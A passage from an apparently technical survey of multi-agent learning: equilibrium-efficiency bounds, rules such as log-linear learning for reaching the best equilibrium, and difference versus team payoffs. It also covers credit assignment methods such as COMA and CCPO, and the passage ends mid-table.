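The bound of 5/2 depends on a similar convention, that the cost line is not negative when extended back to zero users. A machine that takes 1 second for the first task and 2 seconds for each later one, because it has to cool down, breaks this rule. Its cost for x tasks is 2x − 1, which is positive for one or more tasks but −1 at zero. Piliouras and colleagues show that if such costs are allowed, the ratio has no upper limit, even with two agents who have two actions each. In one of their games, each agent's cost is 1 at one strict equilibrium and w at the other, where w can be any number above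 1.

Vetta's bound still holds despite this objection if we measure value relative to doing nothing. The proof assumes that the team value is 0 when nobody takes part. Without that assumption, the same steps show that an equilibrium improves on doing nothing by at least half as much as the optimum does. With a running cost of 10 in Game 2, doing nothing is worth −10. The bad equilibrium still adds 11 to that, and the optimum still adds 19. An assessor should therefore check the baseline used for each published ratio before comparing them.

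When the team value is the sum of people's own payoffs, the ratio of the best total to the equilibrium total also depends on the units used for each person's payoffs. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a game in which this ratio is 1.5. Measuring the first player's payoffs in units a third as large triples the numbers, which leaves the equilibrium where it was but raises the ratio to 1.625. The paper proposes multiplying the players' gains over a baseline instead of adding them, which gives a ratio of 9/4 in either case. The problem doesn't arise when the team value is defined separately from the payoffs, such as the area a group of robots covers, because rescaling a robot's payoff doesn't change that area.

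Equilibrium bounds can also understate inefficiency, since agents may never settle. Suppose a large population chooses between two identical roads, where a journey takes xᵖ if a share x of the traffic is on that road. At equilibrium the traffic divides evenly, and each journey takes (1/2)ᵖ. If all the drivers overreact and switch roads together, every journey takes 1, which is 2ᵖ times as long, or 16 times for p = 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning methods can produce inefficiency of this size when agents respond too strongly to delays. The equilibrium bound for such delay functions grows only about as fast as p/ln p.

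Some bounds extend to agents that keep changing their actions, as long as no agent would have done better on average by repeating a single action throughout. Agents can meet this condition even if every one of them, in every round, takes an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Piliouras and colleagues construct learning methods that behave this way, but they design the methods specifically to produce this result, so it shows a gap in the theory more than a likely failure.

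A bound limits how bad any equilibrium can be, regardless of where the agents started or how they reached it. Suppose a team of robots with difference payoffs has settled on a stable joint action worth 11 in a covering task. Even an assessor who doesn't know which other sites the robots could have chosen, or what those sites are worth, can conclude from Vetta's bound that no joint action is worth more than 22, so searching for a better one can at most double the result.

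## Getting agents to the best equilibrium

With team or difference payoffs, the agents in Game 2 can settle on a joint action worth 11 or on one worth 19. Which one they reach depends on where they start and how they adjust, so a designer who has already fixed the payoffs can still improve the result by choosing the adjustment rule.

### One move at a time

The simplest rule lets one agent at a time change its action, and only if the change raises its payoff. In Game 2 it works like this:

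| Start | Team value | If agent 1 gets the first turn | If agent 2 gets the first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 10 | Ends at (B, A), worth 19 | Ends at (A, C), worth 11 |
| (B, C) | 10 | Ends at (A, C), worth 11 | Ends at (B, A), worth 19 |
| (A, C) | 11 | Stays | Stays |
| (B, A) | 19 | Stays | Stays |

If the start and the first mover are random, the agents end at 19 half of the time.

If the agent with more to gain took the first turn, three of the four starts would end at 19. At both joint actions worth 10, one agent can gain 9, which leads to 19, and the other can gain 1, which leads to 11. But if both agents start away from the task, each can gain 10 by going to A, so the rule doesn't determine which should go first.

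If both agents move at the same time, they can cycle, as in the earlier example of a game with a potential. In Game 2 they alternate between (A, A) and (B, C), so the team collects 10 in every round, less than it would collect at either equilibrium.

One way to break the cycle is to have each agent skip its move half the time. Eventually only one agent moves, and the team stops at 11 or 19 with equal probability. Another way is *fictitious play*, in which each agent responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. After one round at (A, A) and one at (B, C), each agent has seen the other choose each of its actions once. Agent 1 then prefers B and agent 2 prefers A, so they stay at 19.

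None of these rules gets the agents out of (A, C) once they are there. If they can practise in a simulator, they can restart. With ten random starts and random turns, the chance that all ten end at 11 is only about one in a thousand.

Some games have better starting points than random ones. In games that economists call *supermodular*, each agent's actions run from low to high, and a higher action by one agent makes the others want to go higher too. Garrido-Merchán describes a method for these games in which everyone starts at the lowest action and keeps choosing best responses, then does the same from the highest. Every equilibrium lies between the two results. With Whiff and Poof, the run stays at 10 if both start out pushing and at 6 if neither does.

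### Log-linear learning

To leave a bad equilibrium one move at a time, some agent has to accept a lower payoff for a while. *Log-linear learning*, which Blume introduced in 1993, allows this in a controlled way:

1. Choose one agent at random. The others keep their actions.
2. The chosen agent works out its payoff for each of its own actions, given what the others are doing now.
3. It picks action aᵢ with probability proportional to exp(uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) / T), where T is a positive number called the *temperature*.
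4. Repeat.

The agent chooses almost at random when the temperature T is high, and nearly always picks a best response when T is low. At (A, C) with T = 1, agent 1 compares 11 for staying at A with 10 for moving to B, and moves with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. A difference payoff gives the same probability because it subtracts the same amount from both payoffs, and that amount cancels in step 3.

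In the long run, the share of time the agents spend at each joint action is

π(a) = exp(W(a) / T) / Σ exp(W(a′) / T),

where the sum runs over all joint actions. To see why, take two joint actions a and a′ that differ only in agent i's action. The chance of moving from a to a′ is proportional to exp(uᵢ(a′)/T), and the chance of moving back is proportional to exp(uᵢ(a)/T), with the same constant. Traffic in the two directions therefore balances if π(a)/π(a′) = exp((uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′))/T). With team or difference payoffs, uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a′) equals W(a) − W(a′), so the formula above balances every pair at once, and the shares stop changing. Physicists use the same process to model particles, as *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) points out.

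For Game 2 the formula gives:

| Temperature | Time at (B, A), worth 19 | Time at (A, C), worth 11 | Time at the other two | Average number of revisions from (A, C) to (B, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.3% | 10.1% | 15.7% | 6 |
| 1 | 99.94% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 44,000 |

A low temperature favours the optimum because its advantage of 8 over the bad equilibrium enters the formula as exp(8/T). But to get from the bad equilibrium (A, C), worth 11, to the optimum, worth 19, the agents must pass through a joint action worth 10. At T = 0.1, an agent revising at (A, C) accepts that drop of 1 only about once in 22,000 revisions, and half of the time the next move returns the agents to (A, C).

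In Game 2, T = 1 is both accurate and fast, because the drop is small and the advantage is large. In other games, accuracy and speed can conflict. If B were worth 6 and C were worth 5, the equilibria would be worth 16 and 15, and the smallest drop on the way from 15 to 16 would be 4. At T = 1, the agents would need about 160 revisions to first reach the better equilibrium, but would spend only 73% of their time there. At T = 0.25, they would spend 98% of their time there, but would need about 35 million revisions to first reach it.

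A designer can start with a high temperature and lower it gradually. A high temperature also works without lowering if someone can record the best joint action so far and return the agents to it. At T = 4, agents who start at (A, C) first reach the payoff of 19 after about six revisions.

### Large teams

The number of joint actions also matters, because agents can spend more time in total at many mediocre joint actions than at the optimum. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, suppose the optimum is worth 1 more than each of the other 9,765,624 joint actions. The agents need a temperature of about 1/19 to spend 95% of their time at the optimum. At that temperature, an agent accepts a drop of 1 about once in 190 million revisions.

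*Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes in any game with an exact potential. The bound assumes a potential scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and at least four actions per agent. Apart from slowly growing terms, it is proportional to N²A⁵e^(4/T) for N agents with A actions each. The bound is very conservative. If one joint action of the ten agents is worth 1 and all others 0, the bound for reaching an expected value of at least 0.9 is about 10⁴⁰ revisions, although testing every joint action would take fewer than ten million steps.

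Maddux and colleagues note that no rule can be fast in every game, since finding even an approximate maximum of a potential is NP-complete. But if the agents are interchangeable, their bound grows only polynomially with the number of agents. They also study a version that needs less information because the revising agent compares its current action with just one randomly chosen alternative. This version has a similar guarantee, and the guarantee for the standard rule still holds when there are small errors in the payoffs.

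### What the formula requires

The formula holds only if W is an *exact* potential. Aligned payoffs aren't enough, because log-linear learning responds to the size of a payoff change as well as its direction. Suppose each agent in Game 2 receives the team payoff, except that agent 1's is multiplied by 20 whenever agent 2 is at C, and agent 2's is multiplied by 20 whenever agent 1 is at A. A change of action still benefits the agent making it exactly when it benefits the team, so the equilibria are the same. But leaving (A, C) now lowers an agent's payoff by 20, while leaving (B, A) lowers it by 9. At low temperatures the agents spend nearly all their time at (A, C), where the team payoff is 11.

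Selfish payoffs can have the same effect. In the stag hunt that Garrido-Merchán analyses, two hunters receive 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. The game's exact potential is highest when both hunt hares, and at T = 0.1 they do so 99.995% of the time. Garrido-Merchán concludes that noisy independent learners select the equilibrium that is safest against a partner's mistakes, even if it isn't the best one. With log-linear learning, though, which equilibrium they select depends on the payoffs. If both hunters receive the team payoff, which is 8 when both hunt the stag, 6 when both hunt hares and 4 when only one hunts the stag, a low temperature favours the stag.

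*The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) shows that these dynamics can fail to select a potential's maximum when the potential isn't exact. They still lead to Nash equilibria in a broader class of games.

The other requirement is that agents revise one at a time. Suppose both agents in Game 1 revise in every round. Each one's next action then depends only on where the other is now, and in the long run their positions are statistically independent. At low temperatures each is at A about half of the time, so all four joint actions are about equally common:

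| Game 1 at T = 1 | Time at an optimum | Average team value |
|---|---|---|
| One agent revises at a time | 99.1% | 13.96 |
| Both revise at once | 50.0% | 10.53 |

Simultaneous revision does little harm in Game 2, which has a single optimum. At T = 1, the agents still spend 99.91% of the time there. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) finds that, in some cases, the long-run distribution under simultaneous revision is a combination of simpler distributions.

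*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) notes that the probability of choosing each agent to revise has no effect on the long-run shares. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, examine how far a designer can relax the other assumptions, including that only one agent revises at a time and that an agent can choose any of its actions at any time.

### When exploring partners hide the optimum

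Log-linear learning assumes that an agent can work out what each of its actions would pay. Many agents have to learn this by trying actions while their partners do the same. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, designed the *climbing game* to show what can go wrong. Both agents receive the team value:

| Climbing game | b0 | b1 | b2 | Agent 1's average against a random partner |
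|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Agent 2's average against a random partner | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | |

The optimum is (a0, b0), with a payoff of 11. An agent that plays a0 gets 11 only if its partner plays b0, and early in learning the partner chooses almost at random. Action a0 therefore averages −6.3, and a2 looks much better.

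Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and increasingly chooses actions with high estimates. The agents began at (a2, b2), which yields 5 and isn't an equilibrium. Agent 2 then discovered that b1 yields 6 against a2, and agent 1 followed by switching to a1. They stayed at (a1, b1), which yields 7.

Even these improvements happen only when exploration is rare. If agent 1 plays a2 except when it explores a0 and a1 at random, b1 beats b2 only if agent 1 explores less than 8% of the time, because a0 with b1 gives −30. Agent 1 then switches to a1 only if agent 2 explores less than 5.4% of the time. For a0 to become worthwhile after that, agent 2 would have to choose b0 at least 77% of the time and b1 otherwise, which it has no reason to do.

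Under a difference payoff, a0 still averages 10 less than a2, because the amount subtracted depends only on the partner's action.

Letting agents observe each other doesn't help much either. Claus and Boutilier compared learners that track only their own actions with learners that estimate a value for every joint action. The joint-action learners did only slightly better in a simple coordination game. They had estimates of which joint actions were good, but still rated each of their own actions by its average value against the partner's past behaviour.

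The penalty for miscoordination determines how serious the problem is. Claus and Boutilier's *penalty game* has two optima with a payoff of 10, a safe equilibrium with a payoff of 2, and a penalty k that the agents receive if they aim for different optima. If the partner chooses uniformly at random, an action that belongs to an optimum has an average payoff of (10 + k)/3 and the safe action has an average of 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average when k is below −8. In their experiments, the agents reached an optimum less often as the penalty grew.

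One remedy is to judge an action by the best payoff it could achieve with a cooperative partner. In the climbing game, the best payoffs for agent 1's actions are 11, 7 and 6, so a0 ranks first. This rule alone did poorly in the penalty game with k = −10, because both optima looked equally good and the agents couldn't agree on one. Claus and Boutilier then weighted each best payoff by the probability that the partner would play the matching action, and the agents reached an optimum every time. Mixing the best payoff with the ordinary average also worked every time, and the agents lost less reward while learning.

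Agents that see only their own rewards can be *lenient*, which means they ignore many low rewards early on. Suppose each agent rates an action by its highest reward in three tries against a random partner. On average, a0 then scores 6.6 and a2 scores 5.5, so agent 1 prefers a0. Agent 2 prefers b0 for the same reason. But a lenient agent can also ignore low rewards that its partner didn't cause, and may come to prefer an action that got high rewards by chance.

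Log-linear learning does well in the climbing game because a revising agent compares its actions while its partner's choice stays fixed. At T = 1, the agents spend 97% of their time at the optimum. Starting from (a1, b1), they take about 3,300 revisions to reach it, usually through joint actions with a payoff of 0, which lets them avoid the −30 payoffs.

### Do difference payoffs make the optimal action more likely?

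Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, offer a proof that difference payoffs help in games like this. They model learning with the *replicator* rule, which multiplies the probability of each action by

(fitness of the action) / (average fitness),

where an action's fitness is its expected payoff and the average weights each action by its current probability. Their theorem covers optimal actions with below-average fitness, such as a0 at the start of the climbing game. It states that such an action has a higher probability after the next step with a difference payoff than with the team payoff.

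The theorem is correct, but the advantage comes from adding the same positive number to every action's fitness, not from the counterfactual. The rule needs positive fitness values, so Colby and Tumer subtract the average over the agent's own actions and then add the largest payoff in the game. Together, these two steps add that positive number, and the proof uses no other property of the difference payoff.

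Adding a constant to every fitness slows selection. If an action has fitness 2 and the average is 5, its probability is multiplied by 2/5 = 0.4. Adding 5 to every fitness raises this factor to 7/10 = 0.7, so the action's probability still falls, but more slowly. The constant also slows the growth of the optimal action's probability once its fitness is above average. With fitness 8, its factor would fall from 1.6 to 1.3.

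The climbing game shows that the team payoff can have the same advantage. Add 30 to every payoff so that none is negative, and let both agents start by choosing at random:

| Agent 1's payoff | Constant added to every fitness | Probability of a0 after one step (33.3% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 0 | 29.7% |
| Difference, as Colby and Tumer define it | 14.4 | 31.0% |
| Team plus the largest payoff | 41 | 31.9% |

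The team payoff with a large constant added does better than the difference payoff by the theorem's measure. But in the continuous-time version of the rule, an action's growth rate is its fitness minus the average, so the constant cancels and the team and difference payoffs lead to the same path. Garrido-Merchán notes that some common learning rules approach this version as their steps get smaller.

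Colby and Tumer also illustrate the theorem by examining which starting points lead to which results. Slower selection may change where some runs end, because large steps can overshoot, but a designer could also slow selection by choosing a smaller step size. If difference payoffs help agents find better equilibria, there must be another reason, such as making it easier for agents to learn from noisy rewards.

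### Agents that share one strategy

Designers often give all agents the same program, or train a single strategy that every agent uses. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study teams that improve such a shared strategy in small steps. They assume that the agents are interchangeable and all receive the team payoff.

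In Game 1, the best shared strategy is to choose A with probability 5/7, which yields about 11.1 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent whose partner uses that strategy expects the same 11.1 from either site. Emmons and colleagues prove that every local optimum among shared strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so no agent can gain by changing its own strategy, however large the change. If one agent could gain by switching to some action, all the agents could shift a very small probability ε towards it. The chance that exactly one of them changes its action would be proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more do would be proportional to ε². For small enough ε the team would gain, so the shared strategy couldn't have been a local optimum.

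Retraining just one agent therefore can't improve the result, but retraining both at once might. If agent 1 raises its probability of choosing A by 0.1 and agent 2 lowers its own by 0.1, the expected team value rises by 0.14. Continuing in the same direction takes them to (A, B), which is worth 14. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from certain games with ties, a locally optimal shared strategy is stable against such joint changes only if it is deterministic.

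In tests on games with 2 to 5 agents and 2 to 5 actions, the best shared strategy found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the game's size. It was never unstable when the highest payoffs always went to agents who chose the same action. Single runs found the best known shared strategy between 24% and 93% of the time, but at least one run in ten found it in at least 87% of games.

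### Raising the target

*Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (Nguyen, White and Nguyen, 2023) presents an algorithm in which agents search for actions that bring the team value up to a target. Each agent tracks its *regret* for every action, which is how much higher the team value would have been on average if the agent had always taken that action. It favours actions with high regret and sometimes tries a random one. If the current team value reaches the target, the agent keeps its current action. Once the agents have settled, the target goes up and they search again.

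The agents don't have to know the highest possible team value in advance. Without an upper bound, however, they can't tell whether a target they have missed is impossible or just hard to find. In Game 2, two agents can collect at most the two best sites, worth 19 in total, so a team at 11 knows that it may be able to do better and that it can stop if it reaches 19.

Nguyen and colleagues state that the algorithm always reaches the best equilibrium, but their proof doesn't establish this for games like Game 2. The proof assumes that the weighted sum of payoffs is concave and that each agent's payoff is convex in the others' actions. If every agent uses the team value, as the algorithm requires, only a linear W meets both conditions, and a linear W has no suboptimal equilibria. The proof also doesn't cover agents that are at a suboptimal equilibrium while the target is still below the optimum.

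The experiments are more encouraging. In a wireless game with equilibria worth 10 and 8 megabits per second, the algorithm reached 10, while standard regret matching ended at either. The algorithm also did better in a single run with 100 users and 10 base stations. Its drawback is the amount of communication it needs. In every round, each agent tells every other agent what payoff it would receive for each action the other could take, which comes to 99,000 numbers per round with 100 users and 10 stations.

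### Choosing a rule

A designer who has set team or difference payoffs can work through these options in order:

1. **Compute a good joint action and start there.** If it is a strict optimum, no agent will want to leave, and the adjustment rule only has to deal with later changes.
2. **Search in a simulator.** Let agents improve one at a time from many random starts, and keep the best result. If they share a strategy, also try changing two or more of them in different directions.
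3. **Use log-linear learning if agents must search while they work.** Each agent needs to know what its own alternatives would pay, and W must be an exact potential. Begin with a high temperature and lower it only as far as the difference between good and slightly worse joint actions justifies.
4. **Use lenient or optimistic learning if agents have to learn from their rewards.** This suits tasks where low rewards mostly come from partners' exploration. If luck has a large effect on rewards, average more of them before judging an action.
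5. **Avoid simultaneous changes.** If agents can't take turns, have each one revise rarely and at random times, so that two seldom revise together.

Options 3 and 4 can be dangerous if a bad joint action does real damage, such as making two drones collide. A team can't leave a strict equilibrium by changing one agent's action at a time without passing through a worse joint action. If such damage is possible, the agents should search only in simulation, or agree on a new joint action and switch to it together.

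## What experiments with learning agents found

Team and difference payoffs have the same equilibria, but agents that learn by trial and error can do far worse with team payoffs. Suppose W is the sum of n independent contributions, one from each agent, and each contribution has variance σ². An agent's team payoff then has variance nσ², of which σ² comes from its own contribution and (n − 1)σ² is noise from the other agents. If the baseline is the agent's absence, its difference payoff equals its own contribution and has no noise.

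With a team payoff, noise slows learning in proportion to the size of the team. If each agent chooses between contributing 1 and contributing 0, and its teammates choose at random, an agent has to try each action 2(n − 1) times to estimate the gap of 1 with a standard error of 1/2. This is 18 tries per action with ten agents and 198 with a hundred. An agent with a difference payoff needs to try each action only once.

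In *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, Wolpert and Tumer call the ratio of signal to noise *learnability*, which is how strongly a payoff responds to changes in the agent's own behaviour divided by how strongly it responds to changes in everyone else's. When W is a simple sum, the team payoff has a learnability of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.1 for a hundred agents. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, they average the inverse ratio over possible changes and call the result *opacity*. The variance given earlier for Game 1 is simpler because it leaves out the agent's own effect.

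The subtraction removes all the noise only if the agents' contributions don't interact. In a covering game, sites an agent never visits cancel out of its difference payoff. But a teammate who may visit the agent's own site still affects whether the agent adds anything there. In Game 1 teammates influence the difference payoff only in this way, which is why the absence baseline left the variance at 14.5. Wolpert and Tumer prove that the subtraction helps most when replacing the agent's action hardly changes how W responds to the others. This is usually true when the agent is a small part of a large system.

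### Sixty agents and seven nights

Wolpert and Tumer tested this in 2001 with a smaller version of the seven-night bar problem described earlier. Sixty agents each chose one night a week for 500 weeks, and a night with y agents was worth y·exp(−y/3). The best attendance again puts most of the agents on one night, for a weekly total of about 6.6, while spreading them evenly gives about 3.4.

Each agent used a simple learning method. It kept a running average of the payoffs it had received on each night, giving more weight to recent weeks, and chose at random, favouring nights with higher averages. Before this, during a training period, all the agents chose nights completely at random.

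Wolpert and Tumer compared the team payoff with difference payoffs that used three baselines, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table's noise column follows from the formula for a night's value. It gives each payoff's approximate variance while the other 59 agents still choose at random, relative to the variance when the baseline is absence.

| Payoff | Noise from the other agents | Result |
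|---|---|---|
| Difference, average action | 0.9 | Converged rapidly to the optimum |
| Difference, absence | 1 | Converged rapidly to a fairly good total |
| Difference, attending every night | 4 | Converged very poorly |
| Team | 20 | Converged very poorly |

All four payoffs are aligned, so the differences come from learning. The third row shows that subtracting a baseline is not enough, because the baseline used there cancels only the agent's own night.

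The average-action baseline did better than the absence baseline, although the two have almost the same noise at the start. Wolpert and Tumer had predicted this ranking from their theory of opacity, but initial noise alone doesn't seem to explain the size of the gap. They set the average action at one seventh of an attendance on each night for every agent, and didn't update it as the agents settled into different habits. This ranking raises doubts about tolls and similar charges, which correspond to the absence baseline.

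Agents learning from the team payoff performed adequately in groups of a few dozen, but performance worsened as the number of agents rose into the hundreds. It worsened much less with difference payoffs, though the size of this advantage depended on the baseline.

In other variants, each agent attended a fixed set of up to six nights a week. With three nights, using the average action as the baseline still gave results close to the optimum. Attending every night was now almost as good a baseline as absence, and all three difference payoffs clearly beat the team payoff. With six nights, attending every night did as well as the average action because the two baselines are nearly the same.

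The learners' settings don't explain the ranking. In their companion paper on reward functions, Wolpert and Tumer used the best temperature for each payoff, where temperature sets how randomly agents choose their actions. The team payoff's best temperature was about ten times as high as that of the difference payoffs, and it still did worse. The average-action baseline worked over the widest range of temperatures, which is useful to a designer who cannot tune every agent.

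The routing experiments from the same period tested alignment more than noise. They compared difference payoffs with shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its packets by the route that looks fastest for them. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* (1999) reports average costs up to 32% higher under shortest-path routing, even though the shortest-path routers had more information. The difference-payoff routers also avoided Braess's paradox in those simulations, though the later journal version, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, reports that they "almost always" avoided it.

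These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used very simple learners, and the bar problem is a single choice repeated every week. Most current work trains neural networks on tasks with many steps, where the counterfactual is harder to define.

### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, a designer can replace one action at one step or remove the agent for the whole episode. A small example shows the difference. At the first step, an agent either prepares, which costs the team 1, or idles, which costs nothing. If it has prepared, the team collects 10 at the second step, whatever the agent does then. Preparing therefore yields a total of 9 and idling yields 0. Suppose the agent currently does each half of the time:

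| Credit for the first action | Prepare | Idle |
|---|---|---|
| Team total | 9 | 0 |
| Team total minus the total without the agent | 9 | 0 |
| Team total minus the average over the agent's first actions | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Difference payoffs calculated at each step, then added up | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three kinds of credit favour preparing, but the last favours idling because it doesn't count the benefit of preparing. The team collects 10 at the second step whatever the agent does then, so the agent's difference payoff for that step is 0, and the calculation doesn't connect the 10 to the earlier preparation.

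**Replacing one action.** *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) uses the third kind of credit in COMA, the critic-based method described earlier. The critic predicts the team's total future reward, so the credit can include the benefit of preparing for later rewards.

The critic takes the other agents' actions as an input and produces one prediction for each of the agent's own actions. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs five outputs instead of 9,765,625, one for each joint action. The agents use the critic only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

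Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each agent controlled one unit and had a restricted field of view. On average, COMA did significantly better than other methods that train agents with a critic. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that COMA's baseline doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

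Removing the agent for the whole episode gives one number for everything it did. In an episode of 100 steps, when the agent tries to judge one action, its other 99 add noise. Rerunning the episode without each agent can also take a lot of computation. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, avoid the reruns when the system is linear. The final state is then a sum of separate effects, one for each agent's initial move, so they can subtract one agent's effect from the observed final state.

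Wolpert and Lawson also found that, in simulations with 50 learning agents, some payoffs that were slightly misaligned but much less noisy consistently led to higher team values than exactly aligned ones.

**Adding up difference payoffs from each step.** *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2025) uses the last kind of credit in the table. At each step, the method subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions from the reward received, then adds up the differences. This avoids COMA's critic, which is hard to train because its targets depend on its own changing predictions. If the reward function is unknown, the method trains a network to predict only the immediate reward, which is an ordinary regression problem. The paper reports that its methods can significantly outperform others, particularly with more agents.

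Castellini and colleagues' choice also limits the effect of prediction errors. COMA takes both the chosen action's value and the average from its critic, so an error about one action can change which action looks best. Castellini and colleagues use the observed reward for the chosen action and the network only for the subtracted average. At a single step, an error in that average is the same for all the agent's actions, so it doesn't change which one looks best.

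However, their proof that the subtraction never changes the average update is incorrect in general, because it treats the subtracted term as independent of the agent's current action. The term includes rewards in later states, which that action may affect. In the example above, the subtracted total is 9.5 after preparing and −0.5 after idling, so learning moves the agent towards idling. The proof holds if an agent's action has no effect on later states or on the other agents' later actions. A designer should therefore use this method only where such effects are small, or check it against credit that includes them.

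### Which guarantees carry over

The equilibrium guarantees still hold if we treat an agent's entire policy, its rule for acting in every situation, as a single action. W is then the expected total for the episode. If the designer reruns the episode without agent i and lets the others follow their own policies, agent i's policy cannot affect the subtracted term. Every optimal combination of policies is then an equilibrium. Reusing the others' recorded actions would take less computation, but the guarantee fails if those actions were reactions to agent i.

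The bound of one half for the worst equilibrium is less likely to carry over. It requires diminishing returns across whole policies, which many tasks lack. For example, one robot may have to open a door before another can do anything useful, so each robot contributes more when the other takes part.

COMA has a weaker guarantee. Its updates are on average the same as those for the team payoff, so under standard assumptions about the critic and step sizes it converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the agents' networks raises the expected total. This optimum could still be a suboptimal equilibrium, like (A, C) in Game 2. It might not even be an equilibrium, because a large change to one agent's network could raise the expected total.

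In practice the critic may also be wrong. The wildfire study described earlier found this when it compared the credit critics assigned to actions with the actions' measured effects.

### Language models that think and solve

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO) trains pairs of language models on mathematics. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and writes the final answer. With a shared reward, both receive credit whenever the answer is right, even if the Thinker's message was useless.

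The Thinker's credit is the score of the joint answer minus the score of a solo answer, which the Solver generates without the Thinker's message. Generating a new answer instead of keeping the joint one is correct because the Solver's reaction to the message is part of the Thinker's effect. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver receives a blend of the joint and solo scores.

The main comparison trained models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and compares their rewards. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent, first with the shared reward and then with counterfactual credit. MATH500 has problems of the same kind as the training set.

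| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | AIME25 | Gaokao2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | – | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | – | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 13.3 → 10.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 13.3 → 6.7 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

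Counterfactual credit did better in 13 of the 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500. But each score comes from a single training run, and most of the differences are small. A score near 78% on MATH500's 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The largest loss, 12.5 points on AMC23, amounts to five of 40 questions.

Counterfactual credit lost its advantage on MATH500 in two of three comparisons that used another training method, GSPO. One model scored 84.4% with counterfactual credit and 87.0% with the shared reward, and a mixed pair scored 87.0% with counterfactual credit and 87.2% with the shared reward. In another experiment, the two models rated themselves and each other, though the reward still depended mostly on whether the answer was correct. This did at least as well as counterfactual credit on MATH500 in all three GSPO comparisons.

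Counterfactual credit also requires more computation. With four samples per problem, it adds four solo answers to the four messages and four joint answers, so there are 50% more texts to generate and twice as many answers to score. The comparisons did not give the shared reward the same amount of computation.

The gains may be small because GRPO already subtracts the average reward for each problem. Suppose the pair and the Solver alone each solve a problem 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average square of the training signal is 0.9 for the raw reward, 0.18 after subtracting an independent solo score, and 0.09 after subtracting the average reward. With GRPO, a separate solo score for each message therefore only adds noise. Averaging the solo scores first would subtract the same amount from every message's reward for that problem, and GRPO's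 own subtraction would cancel it. Any real gain must then come from how CCPO rescales the credit or from the Solver's different reward.

The Thinker's credit is aligned before rescaling, because its message cannot affect the solo answer. CCPO then standardises the credit using running averages, compresses it with a tanh function and normalises it again within each problem. For any one problem, a message that makes a right answer more likely still receives more credit on average. But the rescaling weights some problems more than others, so a change that helps on heavily weighted problems and hurts on others can raise the Thinker's payoff while lowering overall accuracy. Ordinary GRPO has a similar defect, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each problem.

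Even before this normalisation, the Solver's payoff isn't aligned with W, because it also rewards solo accuracy. The weight on the joint score is one half when the Thinker has made no difference on average, and rises when the Thinker has been helpful. If the two scores have equal weight and vary equally, a change that raises solo accuracy by 10 points and lowers joint accuracy by 5 raises the Solver's payoff. Rewarding solo accuracy may still be a sensible safeguard against poor messages.

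### Estimating credit without extra scoring

COSAC, a method from Deshmukh and colleagues, estimates the credit described earlier for teams whose agents act in a fixed order, without extra scoring. It fits a simple model of the team reward, usually a sum of one term per agent, to the runs already collected. It then samples how later agents would respond to different actions and uses the fitted model to predict the resulting team reward.

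The exact version of this credit is aligned on average, because the subtracted term depends only on earlier agents' actions and what the agent usually does. The estimated version is aligned only if the fitted model ranks the agent's actions correctly. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the estimate's bias disappears when the fit is exact.

Their first tests used an artificial task in which each agent chooses among four actions and sees the earlier choices. This table gives average regret, a normalised measure of the reward lost during training, for the same number of scored runs:

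| Credit | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
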